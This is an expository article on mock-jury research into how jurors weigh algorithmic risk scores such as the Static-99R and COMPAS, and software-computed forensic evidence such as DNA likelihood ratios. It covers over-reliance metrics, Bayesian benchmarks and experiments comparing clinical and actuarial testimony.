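# Mock jury deliberation over algorithmic risk scores and AI-generated forensic evidence

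## Mock juries and the machine outputs that reach them

A mock jury is a group of research participants who follow a simulated trial, discuss it and try to agree on a verdict. Each member is called a mock juror, as is a participant who judges the trial alone. Psychologists and legal scholars have run such simulations since the 1950s to find out how lay people handle evidence. Some of that evidence now comes from computer programs, which may estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or report that a suspect's face resembles one on a security camera.

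When jurors learn that software has rated a man as high risk or matched his face, probably none of them can check the program. Deliberation (discussion among jurors that aims at a joint decision) could weaken or strengthen their deference, which here means adopting a machine's conclusion in place of one's own judgment, whether or not the machine is right. If one juror asks how often the program is wrong, the others might begin to doubt it. Jurors who each half-trust the output might instead become more confident in it when they find that everyone else in the room trusts it too. Few experiments have tested this question directly, so much of the answer has to come from studies of individuals who see a machine's output and of juries that discuss older kinds of expert testimony.

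*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a paradox in how courts use experts. Judges and jurors need experts because they lack the experts' knowledge, yet they must decide whether the experts' evidence is sound. This problem predates software, but software can extend it to the experts, who may not be able to say how a program reached the result they present.

### Where juries meet risk estimates

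An algorithmic risk score is a number or category, computed by a fixed or learned rule, that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or be violent. A fixed rule can be as simple as a points table. For example, the Static-99R, which is widely used for men convicted of sexual offences, has ten items, including age at release and earlier sexual offences, and the evaluator adds up the points. A program produces a learned rule by searching past cases for patterns that predict reoffending. Expert testimony is called actuarial when the opinion is based on a statistical instrument of either kind, and clinical when it is based only on interviews, records and experience.

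Most juries never hear algorithmic risk scores or AI-generated forensic evidence. A trial about guilt concerns what the defendant did, so an estimate of what he may do next does not belong in it. In the United States, juries hear such estimates mainly in capital sentencing and the civil commitment of sex offenders.

In Texas, a jury that has convicted someone of capital murder must decide whether he would probably commit further violent crimes and so remain a threat to society, and he can be sentenced to death only if the jurors unanimously answer yes. In some other states, future dangerousness is one aggravating consideration among several. Claussen-Schulz, Pearce and Schopp (2004), in *Dangerousness, Risk Assessment, and Capital Sentencing*, examined how risk assessment fits the Supreme Court's two demands on such decisions: "guided discretion", meaning the law must steer the choice of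 a death sentence, and "individualized assessment", meaning the sentencer must consider the particular defendant. They concluded that expert testimony on dangerousness could undermine the sentencer's efforts to meet these demands. A risk score could conflict with the second demand because it gives the rate at which people with similar features reoffended, while the jury must judge one defendant.

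Predictions of this sort can affect the outcome a good deal, at least in simulations. Holmes and Beazley's review of mock-juror experiments, *Juror Decision-Making Concerning Defendants with Mental Health Conditions*, includes a 2010 study by Cox and colleagues in which 144 students read a capital murder case. The researchers varied the predicted level of future violence and whether the defendant was diagnosed with psychopathy. Students chose the death penalty more often when the predicted level was high, with or without the diagnosis. The experiment concerned a forecast of violence in general, so it cannot show whether the students would have treated a computed score differently from a psychiatrist's opinion.

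Civil commitment is the closer match. About twenty states and the federal government can confine a person after his prison term ends if a court finds that a mental abnormality makes him likely to commit further sexual violence. Several of the states, including Texas, California and Washington, allow a jury to decide. Experts in these hearings often report scores from instruments such as the Static-99R, so real jurors have to weigh a computed estimate, often while opposing experts disagree about what it means.

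Risk scores usually go to professionals rather than juries. Judges see them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In most states judges also set the sentence in non-capital cases, though juries set some felony sentences in states such as Texas and Kentucky. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, with warnings about its limits. Parole boards use similar instruments to decide on early release. An experiment that gives lay people a bail score therefore usually asks them to make a decision that no jury makes. It may still show something about how people discuss a score, but it is weaker evidence about juries.

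### Forensic results that software computes

Juries are more likely to encounter machine output in an ordinary criminal trial, where the question is who left a trace or who appears in a recording. In machine-produced forensic evidence, software analyzes crime-scene material or recordings and computes the conclusion, and the party offering the evidence discloses this. The main kinds differ in how far the software goes beyond what a human examiner could do unaided.

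Software for mixed DNA analyzes samples that contain genetic material from several people, often in tiny amounts. It models how the contributors' profiles could have combined and reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA result is under two competing hypotheses. A ratio of one million means that the result is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if some unknown person did. This does not make the odds of his guilt a million to one, because those odds also depend on the rest of the case, and there may be an innocent reason for his DNA to be there.

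Face comparison software converts two faces into sets of numbers and scores their similarity. Police mostly use it to search a database for leads, so a jury may hear only from the witness or examiner who later confirmed the match. Firearm comparison software scans the microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases and scores how similar they are. Fingerprint software scores the similarity of the ridge patterns in two prints. The US Army's criminal investigation laboratory announced in 2017 that it had adopted one such program, FRStat, to give statistical support to its examiners' fingerprint conclusions (Swofford and Champod, 2022, *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*).

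Enhanced video is a looser category. Older tools adjust brightness or steady the picture. Newer ones enlarge a blurred image by predicting the missing detail from patterns in other images, so the sharper picture may contain things the camera never recorded. In 2024 a judge in Washington State refused to let the jury in a murder case see an AI-enhanced video.

The push towards computation came partly from criticism of human examiners. A 2009 National Research Council report found that many forensic methods lacked studies establishing their validity, and later expert committees told examiners to stop claiming more certainty than their data could support. Statistics and software offered a remedy but made the analysis less open. Swofford and Champod describe court disputes over whether the makers of DNA software must disclose their source code, which some treat as a trade secret. They add that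 disclosure would reveal less about programs that learn their own rules, because even the developers may not understand how such a program works. They also discuss an earlier survey in which fingerprint examiners who opposed probabilistic reporting commonly doubted that jurors would understand it.

Synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video or text that AI has made and that someone may pass off as genuine recordings or documents, pose a separate problem. Jurors who hear a DNA likelihood ratio know that a program produced it and must decide how far to trust the program, whereas jurors who watch a fabricated confession may not know that a program was involved and must decide whether the confession happened at all. They may believe a fake, or dismiss a real recording because they have heard of fakes. Both are mistakes about where the evidence came from, so we learn little from them about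 deference to machines.

### How a mock-jury experiment runs

Researchers simulate juries because they can hardly ever watch real ones. In 1955 members of the Chicago Jury Project, the University of Chicago programme that began systematic jury research, audiotaped several deliberations in a federal court. The protest that followed led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, according to Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) in *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 45 years of research on deliberating juries. Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, still calls the study of live criminal deliberation "all but impossible" and adds that each indirect method is open to criticism.

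A full experiment has seven steps. For example, suppose a team wants to know whether a computed score carries more weight than a clinician's opinion in a commitment hearing.

The team first recruits 240 people. Researchers usually choose undergraduates, because they will take part for course credit. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) counted 113 simulations in the first twenty years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior* and found that 65 per cent used students as jurors. Other teams pay members of the public or, less often, approach people reporting for jury duty at a courthouse.

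Trial materials range from a one-page summary to a filmed trial with lawyers' speeches, cross-examination and instructions from a judge. Written materials made up 55 per cent of Bornstein's sample. Studies with deliberation seem to have used somewhat richer materials. Devine and colleagues report that most of those after 1985 used audio or video. Perhaps researchers who make the effort to assemble groups are also more willing to film a trial.

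Then the team assigns participants at random. Half hear an expert conclude from interviews that the man is likely to reoffend. The other half hear the same expert reach the same conclusion from a risk score. Everything else in the hearing stays the same, so any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from the score. This is the main advantage over real trials, where cases with a score differ from cases without one in many other ways.

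Before deliberating, each participant privately records a verdict. Most research teams also ask participants how confident they are, and some test how much of the evidence and instructions they understood.

The participants now form forty juries of six and deliberate, often on camera. Recordings let the team track who speaks and for how long, note when the first vote takes place, and sort what people say by topic. In this example the team would want to know how often anyone mentioned the score, and whether anyone challenged it. Devine and colleagues found that the time allowed for deliberation ranged across studies from one minute to no limit. Thirty minutes was typical, which is short for a decision about a man's liberty.

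Each jury then returns a verdict or reports that it cannot agree. Finally, every participant privately records an individual verdict again. This shows whether jurors who switched to the group's verdict were persuaded or merely gave way, since those who gave way return to their first view in private.

A careful team adds a comparison group whose members think the case over alone for the same half hour and then answer again. People revise their opinions when they get a second look, and without this group the team could mistake those changes for an effect of discussion.

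Studying deliberation requires many participants. The 240 participants yield 240 individual verdicts but only forty group verdicts, with twenty on each side of the comparison, which is a small sample. Devine and colleagues note that many studies with deliberating groups reported no analysis of jury verdicts, typically because the samples were small or the verdicts varied too little.

### What individual verdicts leave out

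Many researchers stop after the first private verdict, which is cheaper than having mock jurors deliberate. A Scottish Government report on mock-jury research criticises studies that only ask individuals what they think the verdict should be, because real juries have to deliberate. For many purposes, this may not matter much. For example, asking people one at a time is a sensible way to start testing whether they understand a likelihood ratio.

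Verdicts that individuals give before discussion cannot show how discussion changes the effect of a risk score. Suppose 60 per cent of individuals vote to commit the man when they hear a score and 50 per cent when they hear a clinician. After half an hour of discussion, the ten-point gap in those initial verdicts could disappear, because someone in each room pointed out what the score ignores, or it could double.

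Polling mock jurors individually is an imperfect substitute for studying their deliberations, even though first-ballot majorities usually prevail. In interviews with jurors from 225 real trials, the Chicago researchers Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90 per cent of the time. But jurors may talk before they first vote, so a first ballot is not equivalent to a poll of private opinions. A vote count also doesn't show the reasons for the votes. A jury could reject a face match and still convict, as its first ballot predicted, because it found better reasons in the rest of the evidence. A study of deference needs to distinguish that jury from one that convicted because it trusted the match.

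At least one experiment has also found an effect only among people who deliberated. In a 2015 study by Parrott and colleagues, summarised by Holmes and Beazley, mock jurors saw 30 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes of expert testimony about a defendant with schizophrenia. The length made no difference to the verdict ratings of those who did not deliberate, but among those who did, the 30-second group was significantly more punitive than the others. This shows that a study without deliberation can miss an effect, but it is a single result involving a human expert, so it does not establish which way discussion would push a jury with a risk score.

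A fair guess is that about a quarter of the jury studies published before 2000 included deliberation. *The Lay of the Empirical Land*, the opening chapter of Dennis Devine's 2012 book on jury research, estimates that researchers had published about 850 jury studies of all kinds by then. Devine and colleagues could find only 206 with deliberating juries, 70 of them with real juries. That gives a share of about 24 per cent, which is rough because the two counts used different methods. The 206 studies filled more than 250 publications, so the share rises to about 29 per cent if the 850 figure counts publications. The best direct count is a 1979 survey by Robert Bray and Norbert Kerr, cited in the same chapter, which found deliberation in 52 per cent of 72 mock-juror studies. The share has probably fallen since that survey.

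No comparable count covers the years since, when machine outputs began to reach courts in large numbers. The 32 experiments that Holmes and Beazley reviewed, all from 2010 to 2024, give some idea of recent practice in one part of the field. Twenty-seven used written cases and 17 ran entirely online, which makes it easy to recruit hundreds of people but harder to bring six of them together to deliberate. Holmes and Beazley say that this kind of research typically examines individual jurors' decisions.

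## What deference means and how experiments measure it

Comparing verdicts can show that a risk score influenced mock jurors, but not whether they trusted the score too much, misunderstood it or substituted it for their own judgment, each of which can happen without the others.

### Influence, weight, understanding and deference

Evidence can change a juror's verdict without the juror making a mistake. Suppose a juror is inclined to acquit a man of burglary until she hears that DNA software has linked him to blood on the broken window. She understands the result, gives it the weight it deserves, considers it alongside his weak alibi and votes to convict.

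Another juror gives a result too much weight. She knows that a face comparison program wrongly reports a match in one of every twenty comparisons between different people, and she can explain what that means. Before hearing about the match, she put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 10 per cent. The match should raise her estimate to about 69 per cent, but she raises it to 85 per cent. She still acquits, because she would convict only at 95 per cent or more, so her mistake doesn't change her verdict. She hasn't deferred to the program, because she decided for herself how much weight to give the match.

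A juror may wrongly think a likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the laboratory compared 1,000 points of the DNA, and still be right to treat it as strong evidence. He may also have already decided to convict because of security footage. Some misunderstanding is probably common. Aitken and Taroni observe in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, a primer for lawyers, that lawyers, judges, jurors and even forensic scientists do not always handle probability competently, but that doesn't tell us whether their mistakes favour conviction or acquittal.

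Finally, a juror can defer to a program without misunderstanding its output or giving it too much weight. Suppose she correctly believes that a program compares faces better than people do, so she adopts its answer without looking at the footage, much as people trust a thermometer over the feel of a forehead. She has deferred even though she might have reached the same answer by looking.

An experimenter can detect a change in verdicts by random assignment alone, and can test jurors' understanding with a few questions. Claiming that jurors gave a result too much weight requires a standard for the right weight, and claiming that a juror deferred requires some idea of what that juror would have concluded without the machine.

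### Counting how often people follow a machine

Research on AI advice supplies three simple fractions:

- Agreement = final decisions that match the machine's ÷ all decisions
- Over-reliance = wrong machine outputs that people follow ÷ all wrong machine outputs
- Under-reliance = correct machine outputs that people reject ÷ all correct machine outputs

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used all three to compare individuals with groups of three. Their participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with help from COMPAS, the commercial program at issue in *State v. Loomis*.

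Agreement is the easiest to calculate and the easiest to misread. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave people twelve loan applications with AI recommendations, eight of them correct. They point out that someone who follows such an AI two thirds of the time could end up with anything from a third of the answers right to all of them. Here are the two extremes:

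| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 8) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement | 67% | 67% |
| Over-reliance | 0% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 50% |
| Final decisions correct (of 12) | 12 | 4 |

We can't interpret a high agreement rate without knowing how accurate the machine is. COMPAS was right about 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool that Chiang and colleagues used. Someone who agreed with it on 27 of the 30 would have followed at least ten of its 13 wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of at least 77 per cent. Agreeing 90 per cent of the time with a program that is right 99 times in 100 would mean rejecting at least nine correct answers in every 100 cases. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a single correct acceptance rate, so they usually define over- and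 under-reliance by whether the AI was right.

Even the over-reliance rate doesn't prove that the machine changed anyone's mind, because people may make the same mistake unaided. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the machine's. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they reveal the machine's output and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 did this. In about half of the 22, researchers then calculated two fractions that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023: how often people switch to the machine's answer when they were wrong at first and the machine was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong.

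Studies also calculate over-reliance differently, so readers have to check the denominators before comparing rates. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of cases in which they initially disagreed with the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong four times. A person independently makes the same mistake twice, switches to the AI's wrong answer once and keeps her own answer once. She also initially disagrees with three of the AI's correct answers. Her over-reliance rate is three in four, or 75 per cent, under Chiang and colleagues' formula, but one in five, or 20 per cent, under Raees and Papangelis's.

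In the usual mock-jury design, jurors record their first private verdict after hearing the machine evidence. To find out whether a particular juror deferred, researchers would also have to ask for her opinion before she hears that evidence.

### Measuring how far people move

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the machine. The weight of advice is:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

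If a juror puts a man's chance of reoffending at 20 per cent, hears that the program's estimate is 60, and settles on 30, the weight she gives the program is her 10-point shift divided by the 40-point gap between the two initial estimates, or 0.25. A weight of zero means she ignored the program, and a weight of one means she adopted its estimate. If her first estimate was already 60, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined.

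*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. The description was the only factor that independently predicted how far people moved overall, so the way a lawyer introduces a program might matter a good deal. Because the analysis excluded decisions by groups and pairs, it gives no baseline for a jury.

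An average can also hide deference. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, explain that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who never defers but always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from someone who adopts the advice completely 30 per cent of the time and otherwise ignores it. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display and then saw a machine's estimate, and compromise was the most common pattern. A verdict leaves less room for compromise, because a juror must vote either for or against commitment.

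### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Researchers calculate over- and under-reliance rates with hindsight about whether the advice was right. Suppose a fingerprint program is right 95 per cent of the time and a juror can't tell when it is wrong. If she can't do better herself, she should follow it every time, but her over-reliance rate will then be 100 per cent because she will have followed it in every case where it was wrong.

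Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker has the same information and chooses whichever answer, the human's or the machine's, has the higher expected score. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when the two answers differ. People over-rely if they do this more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they do it less often.

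Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall in people's scores into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the program too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person alone gets 65 per cent of cases right and the program alone gets 70. The baseline is the higher score, 70. An ideal decision-maker who chooses between their answers case by case gets 80, or 78 if she has to follow the program exactly as often as the real person does. The real person gets 72 with the program's help. They divide each loss by the ten points between the baseline and the ideal, so reliance loss is (80 − 78) ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, and discrimination loss is (78 − 72) ÷ 10, or 60 per cent.

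The distinction affects what a court should tell jurors. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. The participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their results very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

Their reanalysis of a study on predicting re-arrest also suggests that asking people for a first answer, which lets researchers measure deference, may change how much people defer. Those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the algorithm's prediction straight away, though a slightly higher discrimination loss.

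### How far a match should move a juror

All the measures based on correctness need cases with known answers. Researchers can look up whether a real defendant was arrested again, but a fictional robbery has no culprit to look up. They can instead check whether a juror's belief moved by the right amount, using Bayes' theorem. *An Information Gap in DNA Evidence Interpretation* gives its odds form:

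odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose DNA software reports that the probability of a coincidental match is 1 in 1,000,000. But the process as a whole, from swab to report, also makes errors, and it wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 100 comparisons with someone who did not leave the sample. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, worked out how to combine the two figures. If *m* is the probability of a coincidental match, *f* is the false positive rate, and the process never misses a true match, then:

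likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [*m* + *f* × (1 − *m*)]

Here that is 1 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.00999999), or almost exactly 100. If the other evidence put the odds that the suspect left the sample at 1 to 100, they are now about even. A juror who ignored the error rate would multiply by 1,000,000 instead and get odds of 10,000 to 1.

If 100 of 10,100 suspects like this one had left the sample, the laboratory would report a match for all 100. It would also report about 100 false matches among the other 10,000, nearly all because of errors rather than coincidence, so about half of the reported matches would be wrong. More powerful software would barely help, because the likelihood ratio would stay at about 100 even if the probability of a coincidental match were one in a billion.

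The most important figure here is the probability of a falsely reported match, which jurors may never hear. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* reports that experts routinely present coincidence probabilities with DNA evidence, but that courts have rarely heard the probability of a false report. A report by the Australian Law Reform Commission records the suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial when they are far smaller than the chance of error. Experiments have to test whether jurors use an error rate when they do hear it.

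Researchers can apply the theorem by asking jurors for a probability before and after the machine evidence, converting both to odds and dividing the second by the first. The juror who moved from 10 to 85 per cent went from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 17 to 3, so she treated the face match as if its likelihood ratio were 51. If the program never misses a true match, an error rate of one in twenty supports a ratio of only 20.

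This standard is only as good as its inputs. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* argues that every probability depends on what a person knows and assumes, so no likelihood ratio is uniquely correct. An experimenter can reduce the problem by stating an error rate in the trial materials, but jurors who suspect that laboratories understate their errors might reasonably revise their beliefs less than the stated rate implies.

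### Why risk scores are harder

A risk score has no comparable right answer. Suppose 30 per cent of men with a certain score reoffended within five years. The man in the hearing may be ill, or may have threatened someone last week, so a juror who puts his chance of reoffending at 50 per cent could be allowing for something the score leaves out. She also can't simply combine the score with the other evidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios works for independent evidence, but a score such as the Static-99R already counts a man's earlier sexual offences. If the state's lawyer describes those offences too, the juror may count them twice.

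Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle the verdict, because jurors must still decide how much risk justifies confinement. If confining a harmless man is as bad as releasing one who will reoffend, the threshold for confinement is a 50 per cent risk. If releasing the dangerous man is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Two jurors who both put the risk at 40 per cent could therefore vote differently without either misreading the score.

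Researchers also have to choose the score at which the machine counts as predicting that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and Chiang and colleagues followed earlier research in using a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 7, a participant who predicted that a defendant with a score of 5 or 6 would reoffend would have counted as rejecting the machine's prediction instead of agreeing with it. In the re-arrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, no fixed rule linked people's probability estimates to their yes-or-no predictions, so researchers studying deference to a score should collect both.

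### Whether Bayes belongs in a courtroom

Some lawyers and philosophers deny that legal proof is a matter of probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. Only 499 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid to get in, so the chance that a given spectator did not pay is 50.1 per cent. That meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win a lawsuit against a spectator on this basis.

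English judges have objected for more practical reasons. The mathematics magazine Plus describes the 1995 trial of Denis John Adams for sexual assault, in which the prosecution's only incriminating evidence was a DNA match. Estimates of the match probability ranged from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 200 million. A statistician for the defence showed the jurors how to combine the match with the other evidence using Bayes' theorem. The Court of Appeal disapproved because it thought jurors should weigh evidence by common sense and discussion rather than by formula.

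The reply is that the theorem can be a useful check on jurors' reasoning even if it is a poor account of proof. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, argue that legal uncertainty can in principle be expressed as probabilities, though they admit that handling them correctly is far from intuitive. Cohen's example shows that a high probability may not be enough for a verdict, but it doesn't justify a juror treating a process that errs once in 100 comparisons as if it erred once in 1,000,000. The benchmark also doesn't require jurors to calculate anything, since researchers can do that afterwards. This reply seems right to me for forensic matches, as long as researchers use the theorem to judge changes in belief and leave the standard of proof to the law.

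Steven Lund and Hari Iyer raised a narrower objection. They argued that Bayesian decision theory covers only personal decisions, so it can't justify an expert passing a likelihood ratio to someone else who must decide. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) dispute this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, and *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic statistics favour likelihood ratios. Even if Lund and Iyer are right, Bayes' theorem still applies to a juror's own change of mind, which these experiments measure.

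## How individual jurors weigh risk scores

Since about 2000, psychologists have tested whether a statistical risk instrument sways jurors more than a clinician's opinion does, and have mostly found that it does not. This result runs against the common worry that lay people will accept a number in court because it looks scientific. The experiments in this section polled people one at a time, so they show the opinions that jurors would bring to a discussion.

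### Clinicians against statistics

There is a good case that jurors should prefer actuarial risk scores to clinical judgment. A 2009 meta-analysis of 118 studies by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial instruments predicted reoffending by sex offenders more accurately than unstructured clinical judgment did (cited in Scurich and Krauss, 2013, *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*). The US Supreme Court and many state courts have assumed that jurors can tell weaker expert evidence from stronger and weigh each accordingly.

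In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, Krauss and Sales (2001) found that clinical opinion influenced mock jurors more than actuarial testimony did in simulated capital sentencing. The preference persisted even when lawyers challenged the testimony through adversary procedures such as cross-examination, which courts rely on to expose weak testimony. Krauss and Lee reported the same preference in 2003.

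Perhaps jurors find a clinician's opinion more individual than a score. Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004), in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, looked instead at how jurors were thinking. They drew on cognitive-experiential self-theory, which holds that people process information through a slow, analytical rational mode and a quick, intuitive experiential mode. Using the trial materials from the earlier research, they steered 163 mock jurors into one mode or the other. Jurors in the rational mode gave more weight to actuarial testimony, while those in the experiential mode gave more to clinical testimony.

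This suggests that the preference for clinicians depends partly on the situation. A real sentencing hearing, with a grieving family in the room, might well push jurors towards the experiential mode, though the experiment didn't test that.

In *Juror decision‐making in a mock sexually violent predator trial*, Guy and Edens (2003) found little support for the idea that clinical opinion influences jurors more than actuarial evidence. They gave 172 undergraduates a summary of a civil commitment case in which experts on both sides relied on clinical opinion, an actuarial instrument or a rating of psychopathy. Women judged the man in the case more severely when the prosecution's expert called him a "high risk psychopath" than when the expert called him high risk on another basis, but men did not.

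The difference between capital sentencing and civil commitment probably doesn't explain the conflict. Scurich and Krauss describe a 2012 experiment in which Krauss and colleagues showed a videotaped commitment hearing to people called for jury selection, and clinical testimony again had more influence. Perhaps a clinician is more persuasive on film than in a written summary.

How an expert words a number can also change its effect. In a 2011 experiment by Scurich and Richard John, people's decisions about confining a mentally disordered person depended on whether they read that he had a 24 per cent chance of being violent or a 76 per cent chance of not being violent. People who simply deferred to the number would have treated the two versions alike.

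### When the expert changes the score

In real commitment hearings, the same expert often reports a risk score and then adjusts it, so jurors may not have to choose between a score and a clinician's judgment. Scurich and Krauss reviewed published appeal cases and found that experts almost always adjusted the score, and always upwards. These adjustments may well make predictions worse. In a study of 100 cases by Jennifer Storey and colleagues, clinicians adjusted nearly a third of the scores, and the adjustments reduced accuracy.

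Scurich and Krauss asked 362 American adults to read an online summary of a commitment hearing for a man who had nearly finished a ten-year sentence for molesting his three-year-old daughter and four-year-old stepdaughter. Depending on the version, a court-appointed psychologist reported a low score, a high score or no score on the Static-99, the predecessor of the Static-99R. He also judged the risk to be low, judged it to be high, or gave no opinion of his own. When he disagreed with the score, he gave no reason, and he stressed that he had considered the same ten factors as the instrument.

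The nine combinations produced these shares of votes for commitment:

| Psychologist's own opinion | No score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| High risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

Jurors' votes changed much more when the psychologist raised a low score than when he lowered a high one. With a low score, 59 per cent voted to commit if he agreed that the risk was low, and 85 per cent if he said it was high. With a high score, 92 per cent voted to commit if he agreed with it, and 88 per cent if he lowered it.

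Scurich and Krauss concluded that only upward adjustments matter. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that one report of high risk was enough for most jurors to vote to commit. When the score and the psychologist disagreed, 85 to 88 per cent voted to commit, whichever of the two had rated the man as dangerous. These jurors don't seem to have preferred one source over the other.

Each cell contains only about 40 people, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, the gap between high and low risk was 22 points when jurors received only the score and 11 points when they received only the psychologist's opinion. Krauss and Sales found the opposite, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

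Jurors also rated the assessment more highly when it gave a high risk score, with an average rating of 8.5 compared with 6.4 when the score was low. The rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, combined questions about the assessment's accuracy, scientific quality and persuasiveness. Scurich and Krauss attribute the difference to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that supports the outcome one wants and find fault with information that doesn't. They argue that people have no logical reason to judge an assessment by its result.

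That goes too far. Someone with strong evidence that a man is dangerous has some reason to doubt a test that rates him as safe. But these jurors knew little about the man beyond his past crimes, which is weak support for so much confidence. Even so, 89 per cent of those who received no risk assessment voted to commit him.

Some jurors may have been voting to punish the offender. Scurich and Krauss cite a 2007 experiment in which Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose civil commitment for a sex offender who had served too little time for his crime, even when they learned that he posed virtually no risk. A juror who votes to punish could fully understand a low risk score and still ignore it.

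### Machine learning in place of the expert

The Static-99 follows a fixed rule, and people might react differently to a rule produced by machine learning. *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, describes two experiments that compared the judgment of a human expert with machine learning.

In the first experiment, 361 US residents read about a man convicted of setting fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist scanned the man's brain, then either judged the risk of reoffending himself or used a machine-learning program to estimate it from the scans. Participants rated using the program as less ethical (an average of 3.75 on a nine-point scale) than relying on the expert's judgment (4.48), but they recommended about the same punishment in both versions.

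People's punishment recommendations didn't depend on whether the assessment came from the program or the expert, or on whether the assessed risk was high or low. There is therefore no sign that either source influenced the punishment, and the recommendations don't show that people, despite their ethical doubts, relied on the program as much as on the expert. The assessments did affect their estimates of how likely the man was to reoffend, which averaged 7.05 out of 9 after a high-risk assessment and 6.31 after a low-risk one. Fine found no significant difference between the program and the expert in the size of this effect.

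Participants also thought the assessment was more accurate when the risk was high (5.37 out of 9) than when it was low (3.69), much as Scurich and Krauss's jurors did. Here too, whether the source was human made no significant difference. Fine points out that the neuroscientist was involved in both versions, so people may have trusted the program partly because he used it.

In the second experiment, which was about bail, 447 participants each read about three defendants, one accused of arson, one of embezzlement and one of indecent exposure. A forensic psychologist assessed one defendant, a points-based checklist another and a machine-learning program the third. Fine told participants that all three methods were 90 per cent accurate, and each method rated its defendant as generally low risk.

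Participants recommended the psychologist most strongly for use in their own state, with an average rating of 72, followed by the checklist at 64 and machine learning at 54. Their choices between release without bail, bail and jail hardly differed across the three methods. They set average bail at $29,349 with machine learning, $26,109 with the psychologist and $16,323 with the checklist, but Fine suspects that this result was a fluke. They rated defendants as slightly less dangerous when the low-risk assessment came from the psychologist (4.21 out of 9) than when it came from the checklist (4.57) or machine learning (4.56).

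Together, the experiments suggest that people's opinions about algorithms are poor predictors of how they use them. A lawyer who asked potential jurors whether they approved of machine-learning assessments would learn little about how they would vote.

### When a judge and an AI disagree

In Japan, lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested what might happen if an AI also advised them. The AI recommended a sentence rather than estimating risk, so the study is only indirect evidence about risk scores. It does show whether people give more weight to a human authority than to a machine.

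In two preregistered online experiments, participants read about a killing and chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). In half the versions, an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI trained on case law recommended a suspended sentence. In the other half, the recommendations were reversed. The researchers also varied the motive. In the first experiment, a woman killed her husband either to escape his violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because she had pressed him to leave home.

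Watamura and colleagues expected participants to side with the judge when there were mitigating facts, because people tend to think AI lacks empathy. They found no sign of this. Mitigating facts lowered the average rating from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second, but whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference.

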